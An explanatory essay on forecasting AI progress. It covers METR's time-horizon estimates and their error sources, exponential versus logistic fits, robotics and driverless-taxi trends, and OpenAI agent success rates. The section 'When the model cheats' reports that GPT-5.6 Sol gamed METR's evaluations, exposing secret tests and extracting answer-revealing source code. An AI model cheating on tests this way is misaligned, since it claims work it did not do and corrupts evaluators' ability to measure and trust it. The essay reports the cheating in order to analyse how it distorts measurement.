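METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, according to Aigazine. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The revised estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

In a review of its own statistics that month, METR (2026) identified other possible sources of error. The biggest is that about 230 tasks have to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, so the results depend heavily on which tasks are included. The human times are also noisy. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and where METR had to estimate the time, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest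 probably rank there partly because their lengths were overestimated. Correcting for this might cut the newest models' horizons by 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no cut to 60%.

Oddly, failing easy tasks can raise a model's measured time horizon. When METR reran the calculation as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, including those it failed, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and METR has no tasks above 30 hours to constrain it.

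These errors affect the long-run trend much less than they affect the estimate for a single model. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or about 4.6 months per doubling. If METR uses only tasks that it has never published, the Opus 4.6 estimate falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but the doubling time only lengthens to 5.0 months. On either figure, the time horizon has grown by a factor of at least 100 since GPT-4, which is far larger than any of these errors.

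The claim that progress has recently sped up is less secure, because the errors are largest for the newest models. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in the times used for them could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have had stronger programmers attempt the harder tasks. Their quick times would make those tasks look too short, and recent growth too slow. He couldn't test this without data that METR hasn't released.

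Estimates near the top of METR's task set spread out, whereas exam scores bunch together when a test is saturated. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

### When the model cheats

METR also had difficulty measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

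| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Under the usual rule, which counts every cheat as a failure, Sol was no better than Opus 4.6, which had come out months earlier. This rule probably understates what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. Counting cheats as successes puts Sol at least 4.6 doublings higher, equal to a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling, but credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheats left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

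METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but a forecaster can't then count Sol as further evidence for the trend.

### Tasks that a machine can grade

METR needs hundreds of attempts per model, so it favours tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. AI developers also favour such tasks for training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and software rewards the successful attempts, which works best when the software can check success automatically. METR points out that any task it can grade this way could also be used for training. To avoid overestimating performance in real work, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones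 developers train on, which is hard.

Benchmark builders also tend to pick tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. They rarely include tasks that seem hopeless for the next decade, so benchmarks overrepresent areas where progress is coming.

Naam thinks that automatic grading biases tests towards problems with clear answers, even within computer science. METR's November 2026 suite offers some support for this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

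These caveats don't invalidate the measured growth, but they limit it to skill at self-contained tasks with checkable answers. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the time horizons differ widely. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. But those measurements also relied on tasks with a clear pass or fail, so nobody yet has a comparable curve for judgement.

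### Why early data fit both curves

Suppose that the measurements are sound. A time horizon on a logistic curve follows the equation

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = r\,h\left(1 - \frac{h}{K}\right),$$

where $h$ is the horizon, $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ is the growth rate at the very start. The bracket is the share of the ceiling still to go. When $h$ is 5% of $K$, the bracket equals 0.95, so the percentage growth rate has fallen by only 5%. A doubling time of four months has become 4.2 months, and no existing test could detect the difference.

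If a model has a horizon of 40 hours, horizons could keep doubling every four months, or they could follow a logistic curve that began with the same doubling time and has a ceiling of 800 hours.

| Months from now | Exponential | Logistic with a ceiling of 800 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 9 | 190 hours | 160 hours |
| 17 | 760 hours | 400 hours |
| 24 | 2,560 hours | 620 hours |

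After nine months the exponential and logistic curves are less than 20% apart. After 17 months the logistic curve reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling, and stops getting steeper on an ordinary chart. The curves then differ by a factor of 1.9, but METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. Results from several models would distinguish the curves sooner than a result from one, but a forecaster could easily wait more than a year for a clear answer.

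The same arithmetic explains why METR doesn't use logistic curves. When the data cover only the left-hand side of the curve, tiny changes in the points produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR adds that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, which is good evidence against a ceiling just above the present level but almost none against one 20 times higher.

It is also unclear whether "exponential" describes AI progress or the scale used to measure it. Fithian found that among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. GPT-4, at about four minutes, was near the bottom of that range, and o1, at 40 minutes, was just past the top. So some of the tenfold gain between them required little improvement in ability, and later gains of the same factor were harder to achieve. A trend that is a straight line when measured in human time may not be straight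 when measured by difficulty for AI.

### A bend that had supposedly already happened

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani claimed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

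METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to the horizons themselves, minimizing the sum of squared errors in minutes. Estimating GPT-4's horizon at eight minutes instead of four adds 16 to that sum, while missing GPT-5's horizon of two and a quarter hours by a tenth adds more than 180. So a few models from 2025 determine the curve's shape, and models from the previous six years barely affect it.

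The curve also implies a low ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes near GPT-5, the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR had already posted a higher figure in December 2025, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models.

*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the preprint appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". METR added Opus 4.6 to its measurements on 20 February. Even the low end of that model's interval, five hours, is above the implied ceiling, so the simple curve had failed within weeks.

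Ge and colleagues had a more interesting model as well, and it deserves a separate verdict. They split an AI system's ability into a base part and a reasoning part, which multiply each other:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big).$$

Here $b$ (the base part) and $r$ (the reasoning part) are logistic curves in time, and $r$ applies only to reasoning models. The two constants set how much each part contributes. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for $b$ and June 2026 for $r$. On this account, early growth came from larger models and more data, and reasoning became the main source of growth just as those gains were running out. Without another breakthrough, progress would then plateau.

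This model gave almost the same predictions as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so Opus 4.6 couldn't refute it, but later results can. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection, so the model allowed little more than one doubling after that summer. Extending GPT-5's horizon at METR's original seven-month doubling time gives roughly seven hours in July 2026 and roughly 14 after one more doubling. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a work week is nearly three times that. Even allowing for the change of task set, the plateau hasn't appeared so far.

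*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bears on the other half of the story, that base ability had stalled. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models answer with no written reasoning at all, across 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time at questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. That is much slower than METR's trend, which fits the idea that reasoning supplied most of the recent growth, but it doesn't look like a stall. (An average since 2019 could hide a recent slowdown, and answering without written reasoning isn't quite what Ge and colleagues mean by base ability.)

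They had been careful in their claims, saying that they had tested the fit only on the data used to make it, that their model had more parameters than METR's, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Although their curve failed, they were right about the general point that data up to 2025 couldn't exclude a plateau.

### How long should a mysterious trend last?

The blogger Scott Alexander used the paper as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve.) He accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, but complains that people keep announcing that the flattening has begun at whatever moment they happen to be looking. He also cites official forecasts of solar power as an example.

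The best remedy, he says, is to understand what drives the trend, as epidemiologists do when they work out how many people are left to infect. For someone who understands nothing about the process, he recommends assuming the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, a rule called Lindy's Law. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted $T$ years has a $T/(T+s)$ chance of lasting at least $s$ more. If the AI trend began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, so the chance that it changes within the next two is $1 - 7/9$, or 22%.

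The answer, like the doubling time, depends on the start date, though. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in April 2024. If that began a new trend, the trend was about 2.7 years old at the end of 2026, and the chance of a change within two years rises to 43%. The rule also covers any change in the curve's shape, including further acceleration. Alexander's argument works well against someone who is sure the curve is about to flatten, but it is weak as a forecast. He offers it only as a default for people who distrust detailed models.

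The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for deep learning, takes the opposite view. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls it the "trillion pound baby fallacy" to assume that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doing so. A seven-pound baby who did would pass a trillion pounds at the age of 12. He lists shortages of energy or chips, the limits of training for the test, and problems that formal checking can't handle as things that might stop AI progress.

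Marcus doesn't say at what time horizon any of these factors would slow progress, so his argument shows only that progress must slow at some point, which Alexander never denied.

### A chain of S-curves

The two sides may be describing the same process at different scales. Each technique could follow its own S-curve while overall progress continues, because a new technique improves quickly as the old one levels out. Alexander notes that the airspeed record rose this way through several generations of engine, until nobody would pay for the next one.

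Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about such chains. They multiply $k$ identical logistic curves, with inflection points spaced evenly at a distance $\alpha$. Before the first inflection every component is still growing exponentially, so the product grows at $k$ times the rate of a single one. From then on each component that levels off takes its contribution with it. At time $x$ the growth rate is about

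$$k - \frac{x}{\alpha},$$

counted in units of one component's initial rate. With five components, growth starts at a rate of five, falls to four, then three, and ends near zero once the last component has levelled off. A fixed set of techniques therefore gives a curve that slows all the way along. To keep the line straight on a logarithmic chart, researchers have to find new techniques about as fast as the old ones give out.

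The idea of a chain of breakthroughs leaves open how long each will take. Ge and colleagues space the inflection points evenly to simplify the proof, but real breakthroughs may come at irregular intervals. In METR's series, the horizon hardly moved for twelve months after GPT-4, though progress afterwards was fast enough to catch up. If the horizon doubles every four months, a one-year pause means three missed doublings, which leaves it at an eighth of the length a forecaster would expect. Someone who expects another breakthrough because there has always been one so far is extrapolating from very few cases, and has no particular reason to expect a gap of one year rather than five.

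### Does a stricter success rate change the slope?

Marcus also objects that the 50% success rate used in METR's chart is a low bar. He thinks generative AI's main problem is reliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't address. When forecasters worried that Claude Mythos Preview had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure, he replied that the tasks still left plenty of headroom if the required success rate was 80% or 95%.

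He is right about the level. METR itself says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. For a forecast, however, it matters whether the stricter horizon also grows more slowly. The formula for the 80% horizon extends to any success rate $p$ (here with natural logarithms):

$$h_p = h_{50}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If every model had the same $\beta$, a stricter bar would only delay every milestone by the same amount of time. For Opus 4.5 on METR's older task set, the curve gives the following values.

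| Success rate | Time horizon on the fitted curve | Delay at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | none |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 14 months |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | 29 months |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | 45 months |

The last two rows are too uncertain to treat as measurements. METR's curve fits easy tasks poorly, as the experiment with Opus 4.6 showed, and other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR says it can't fit a 99% horizon, because that would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would fail too often, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

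METR's published trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, which suggests that the stricter bar changes only the level. But METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, which weakens this evidence. METR's review ran a better test by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting several kinds of curve to the rest, and checking how well each predicted the missing results. The version with a single $\beta$ for all models did best. So between 50% and 80%, the data give no good reason to think reliability is improving more slowly than the headline figure. Marcus's doubt still stands above 80%, because there are no data for that range.

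A 50% success rate is also an average, and a model can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who could tell in advance which tasks it would always complete could get much more reliable results by using it only for those.

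## Does robotics show a trend of its own?

The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both measure work done on a computer. Change on the scale of the industrial revolution would also have to reach farming, building, transport and care, so it matters whether machines are improving as fast at physical work. There are long records of robot sales, but the data on what robots can do are much weaker. The best measure of robot ability rises several times more slowly than the time horizon for software.

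### Robots in factories

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), an industry association, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The number in operation rose 9% to five million, a rate that would double it in about eight years. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports 542,000 installations in 2024, more than double the number ten years earlier, an average increase of a little over 7% a year.

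The trend in robot installations is real, but it reflects demand. Installations in 2024 were 2% below the record set two years before, although robots had presumably not become less capable. IFR counts any automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes, so a welding arm that repeats one movement all day counts as much as an arm that can pick unfamiliar parts out of a box.

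Robot installations have followed a fairly predictable trend. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* repeats IFR's forecast of 575,000 installations for 2025, which turned out slightly too low. IFR also expects installations to grow about 7% a year and pass 700,000 in 2028. That would continue the past decade's pace, which is much slower than the growth in AI time horizons. Even in South Korea, which has the world's highest robot density, IFR counts 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every nine. The world average is 152 per 10,000.

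Prices would be stronger evidence of whether robots are becoming a better substitute for labour. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that figure is for 2024, when 542,000 robots were installed, the average is about $31,000 per robot. But a single average can't show a trend, and the average would fall if buyers switched to smaller machines, even if no model became cheaper.

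Sales of professional service robots, which work outside factory production, grew by 9% in 2024 and by 24% in 2025, when they reached almost 250,000 units. Nearly half of these robots move goods. Two years with such different growth rates are too few to estimate a trend.

### Hours of driving without help

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the closest thing to a direct comparison between robots and software. It estimates time horizons on nine existing benchmarks from other fields, using mostly public scores.

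METR could fit its usual logistic curve where it had separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks. Where it had only an overall percentage, it assumed a slope $\beta$ of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. The assumed slope can change the estimate a lot. If a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes, and a model scores 70%, the model's horizon is about 13 minutes with a $\beta$ of 0.6 and about 32 minutes with a $\beta$ of 0.3.

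METR's data include RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. METR used 18 of the tasks, took the length of each task's demonstration as the human time, and got the scores from a public leaderboard. Its written findings give growth rates for software, computer use and driving but none for robot arms. METR also wants task-by-task results for RLBench and other benchmarks, to check how strongly task length correlates with difficulty. The two may not correlate at all in manipulation. Threading a needle takes a person a few seconds and carrying a box across a warehouse takes minutes, but carrying the box is much easier for a robot.

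For driving METR used a different method. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving, and a website, Tesla FSD Tracker, collects owners' reports of how far it drives between disengagements, the moments when the human takes over. METR weighted city and highway miles equally and converted distance into time, at 30 miles per hour in the city and 60 on the highway. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, with an average of $k$ minutes between them, the chance of driving for $t$ minutes without one is

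$$P(t) = e^{-t/k}.$$

This falls to one half when $t = k \ln 2$, or about $0.69k$, which METR takes as the 50% time horizon. For example, 200 miles between disengagements would mean 100 city miles in 200 minutes and 100 highway miles in another 100 minutes, so $k$ would be 300 minutes and the horizon about three and a half hours.

Tesla's driving horizon doubled roughly every 20 months, while horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were doubling every two to six months. Over five years, a 20-month doubling time gives an eightfold increase, and METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days for software gives more than a 600-fold increase. METR saw no clear sign of a slowdown in any field it examined, so driving does seem to have its own, much slower exponential trend.

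The same formula shows why such a slow trend is a serious problem for a driver. Nobody would accept a taxi that needs rescuing on half its trips. For a 99% chance of success, $t$ has to be about $0.01k$, which is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon. To bring the 99% horizon up to where the 50% horizon is now takes 6.1 doublings, or about ten years at Tesla's rate. At a doubling time of four months it would take two. (A disengagement isn't a crash, and many are probably just precautions.)

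Driving's slower progress could mean that physical tasks improve more slowly than digital ones, but it could also reflect where the data come from. The Tesla figures come from real roads, whereas METR's other fields are all benchmarks that developers can train for. Software might look slower too if its data came from programmers' daily work, and this study can't separate the two explanations.

The driving data have other weaknesses. Owners may switch the system on only where they trust it, which would make it look better than it is. Tesla is also probably a long way behind Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR says the claim is hard to interpret and Waymo doesn't publish the data METR would need.

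### Driverless taxis

Waymo's paid rides have grown much faster than Tesla's reliability has improved. *Waymo*, a report on the Greek news site Liberal.gr, gives 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026. Rides therefore doubled every 6.6 months on average over those 22 months, which is close to METR's long-run figure for software.

These rides are still a tiny part of the market. Uber handles more than a million passenger trips an hour, so it provides as many trips in under half an hour as Waymo does in a week. If Waymo kept doubling its trips every 6.6 months, it would reach Uber's volume around the end of 2030. In early 2026 Waymo ran about 3,000 cars, each making some 24 trips a day. At that number of trips per car, matching Uber would take about a million cars, which someone would have to build and pay for and cities would have to allow.

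Growth has also been less steady than the two endpoints suggest. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo provided a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, after a slow summer. Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

The number of rides measures how far a company has expanded, so it can grow while the driving software stays the same. The best public evidence on the quality of the driving is crash data. Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. That would be a remarkable safety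 record if outside analysts confirm it. But the analysis makes a single comparison over the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the driving has improved over time.

Waymo's cars also rely on people. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who has built humanoid robots since 1992 and co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he describes three groups of Waymo's helpers. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff tell a car what to do when its software can't work it out, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers have left open.

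A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed this dependence. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, considers the rate of human intervention the key measure for the whole industry, because it determines whether a driverless taxi can make money. The companies may well have this figure, which would best show a trend in driverless taxis, but they don't publish it.

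### Why hands are harder than exams

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests and board games, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is Moravec's paradox, and Brooks gives many current examples. A four-year-old can open a door with a handle she has never seen before. A nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job, apart from lifting heavy parcels. No robot has shown anything close to that, even in a laboratory.

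The paradox explains why robots started so far behind, but not why they should improve slowly. In METR's study, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were much shorter than those for software, lagging by about two years, but they were growing at a similar rate. Robot hands could likewise improve at a similar rate despite starting behind. A forecaster who expects slow progress needs another reason to think so.

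A lack of data may be one thing holding robotics back. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of how people use their hands. In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "data gap" of 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have to collect most of their data in real time or learn from simulations, which get friction and contact wrong.

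Some developers reply that robot models are already improving predictably as data grow. They report scaling laws, which usually have a form like

$$E = c + a N^{-b},$$

where $E$ is the error, $N$ is the amount of data, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that researchers fit to their results. The removable part of the error shrinks as data grow, but $c$ stays. If $b$ were 0.2, halving the removable part would take 32 times as much data.

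In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI reported a law of this kind for its robot model GEN-0, which it had trained on about 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. That is about 31 years of continuous work, which is a lot for robotics but far less than Goldberg's 100,000 years. An hour of handling objects is hardly comparable to an hour of reading, though. Generalist ran the study itself, on its own recordings and robots. Until an outside group repeats the result, it is weaker evidence than the scaling results for language models, which several competing laboratories have found independently.

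Brooks's objection would stand even if the law is real. In September 2025 he argued that developers are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. People reach into a bag and grasp things they can't see, or hold several small objects in one hand while moving one of them, and they do this by sensing and controlling forces. Brooks thinks that current training methods ignore forces and inertia, so that the robot becomes something like a character in a video game. In terms of the formula, he is claiming that $c$ is large. More of the same data would then bring a model closer to a level that still isn't good enough. (He adds a third argument, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, but admits that it might not hold up.)

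Brooks says suction grippers are the one kind that has clearly improved. Over the past eight years they have become much better at picking from jumbled piles, while hands with fingers have progressed very slowly. This supports his view, because a soft suction cup bends to fit whatever it touches, which reduces the need for software control. Brooks isn't neutral, since his company, Robust AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for some customers. But a developer could answer him by publishing a scaling curve for tasks that require touch.

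Hardware also slows the spread of improvements. Once a developer has trained a better language model, everyone can use it the same week. But the world adds only about 600,000 industrial robots a year to a stock of five million, so even if every robot sold next year had a far better hand, only about one in nine working robots would have one by the end of the year. Brooks mentions a humanoid company whose chief executive expects its robots to be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would be about 13 million machines, more than twice the number of industrial robots now working worldwide.

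### How dated forecasts about robots turned out

The confident forecasts have done badly. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that leading executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he finds that none of those had come true by then.

Brooks published his own predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Here are the main ones about robots and driverless taxis:

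| Prediction | Date Brooks gave in 2018 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | not before 2025 | Waymo reached ten by March 2026, with remote helpers |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | 15 cities by late September |
| Driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one major city | not before 2032 | Waymo offers something close, with remote helpers |
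| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any home | not before 2026 | none by mid-2026 |
| Robot that takes a parcel from the van into the house | demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | no plausible demonstration |
| Robot that helps elderly people physically in several ways | not before 2028 | no dependable demonstration of even one way |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | between 2030 and 2040 | undecided |

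This is a good record, but most of the predictions are of the form "not before", so they can fail only if something arrives early. Such predictions are fairly safe in a field where nearly everything arrives late. Brooks says he was a little too optimistic overall. He had hoped to see a parcel robot in a laboratory by now.

The prediction in the third row looks like a miss. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like what he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. He doesn't count it as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and the companies had promised cars that would need no help. That is a fair complaint about the companies, but most people who read the prediction in 2018 would probably accept a taxi with nobody at the wheel as driverless, and a confident forecaster who redefined a term this way would get little sympathy.

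In mid-2026 Brooks also declared his 50-city prediction correct, 18 months before its date. He now counted taxis with remote helpers, but expected Waymo to finish the year in ten cities and didn't believe it could grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo was already in 14 cities at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Las Vegas became the 15th later that month.

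Waymo had therefore gone from five cities to 15 in about nine months. If it keeps multiplying at that rate, it reaches 50 around August 2027 and Brooks is wrong. If it keeps adding the same number of cities every month, it has about 32 at the end of 2027 and he is right by a wide margin. The straight line seems more plausible, since each city needs its own cars, depots and permits, but three-quarters of a year of data can't decide it. (Waymo may also launch in only part of a city.)

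Lee also made a bet about driverless cars, with his friend Ryan Avent in 2010. Lee won when it came due in March 2026, the same month Waymo reached 500,000 rides a week. A bet with one deadline tests a prediction about a date, but it gives little evidence of how fast the technology was advancing when the deadline arrived.

The median forecasts of AI researchers in a large 2016 survey were about 2022 for a robot that could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, about 2024 for one that could assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, and about 2028 for a two-legged robot that could beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets.

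Robots seem to have missed the first two dates. In January 2026 Brooks called the grasping in the humanoid companies' own videos painfully slow, and said that a person operated the robot remotely whenever the companies showed manipulation to a live audience. He had seen no robot handle several small objects in one hand, as people routinely do when building with LEGO.

The race isn't due yet, and of the three feats it suits present methods best. A runner doesn't have to handle anything, and developers can simulate one movement millions of times. Running speed would also be easy to measure in metres per second and compare with human records, but it would be a poor guide to the other two feats. Brooks notes that humanoids dance and somersault on hard floors after training for exactly those conditions, and that a towel or a sheet of cardboard on the floor is still a hazard for them.

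## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

An AI model that passes software tests may still fail at office work, and a robot that can somersault may trip over a towel. Tests show how well a model handles prepared tasks, but forecasts of large economic change assume that it will do about as well on tasks nobody has prepared. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves) succeed at tasks from the companies' own staff. These figures allow a rough first comparison.

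### What benchmark tasks leave out

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin quotes its list of differences to criticise METR. The tasks are scored automatically, so few involve open-ended problems or value judgements. The model never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. It rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result.

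In its January 2026 note, METR adds that benchmark tasks need little context. A competent programmer can do them without having seen the code before. Someone who has maintained a program for years knows why an odd-looking line is there and which customer will complain if it changes, and often nobody has written this knowledge down. Marcus objects that even the longest tasks on METR's chart take a day or two, while a software engineer may oversee a project for months or years.

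Long projects also require repeated success. If a job consists of ten tasks in a row and the model succeeds at each 80% of the time, it completes the whole job only $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the time. If it succeeds at each task 99% of the time, it completes the job 90% of the time. This assumes that nobody catches errors along the way, but in practice people usually check.

Checking makes an unreliable model useful, but it takes time. Suppose that writing the instructions and checking the result take a share $c$ of the time a person would need for the task. The model succeeds with probability $p$, and after a failure the person starts again from scratch. Then

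$$\frac{\text{time with AI}}{\text{time without AI}} = c + (1 - p),$$

so handing over the task saves time only if $p$ is larger than $c$.

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 is the best-known case in which AI slowed people down. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The best models of the time could already complete tasks on METR's tests that take people about an hour.

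That slowdown result is now out of date. A follow-up study suggested that AI saved time, but METR considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so kept some tasks out of the experiment. By February 2026, METR was also using transcripts of coding agents to estimate time savings. The developers' misjudgement is the more lasting finding, because many later claims about AI at work rely on users' own accounts.

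### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gave success rates for tasks that the company's researchers had handed to coding agents. OpenAI updated the figures in November, in a second report also called *Research acceleration*. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
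|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The success rates included tasks that people had helped with. Over the previous six months, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November comparison uses an updated method and counts only unaided success, so the two sets of figures don't form one series.

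Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, because models tend to do worse on tasks whose success is hard to determine. It may also mean that OpenAI's data over-represent checkable tasks, as METR's do, though surely to a lesser extent.

The rates also differ widely by kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. The rate was 25% for code that runs finished models and serves them to users. iXBT also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis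 and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The time a task takes a person is a doubtful measure of difficulty for some of this work. A person who watches a training run for four hours may spend most of that time waiting, so an agent that does the same hasn't necessarily done anything as hard as four hours of programming.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model. Moving a fifth of all tasks from the category with the lowest success rate (25%) to the one with the highest (79%) would add 11 percentage points. But the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 points. To explain all of that, more than two-fifths of the tasks would have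 had to move from the lowest category to the highest, which seems unlikely in seven months. Changes in task choice could also have lowered the success rate, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work. In September OpenAI said that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. If instructions and checking take half an hour of a three-hour task, then $c$ is one-sixth. At March's success rate of 23%, delegating would save 6% of the person's time, and at October's 46% it would save 29%. The success rate doubled, but the saving rose almost fivefold, because in March the agents were only just worth the trouble. (The example assumes that the person notices every failure.)

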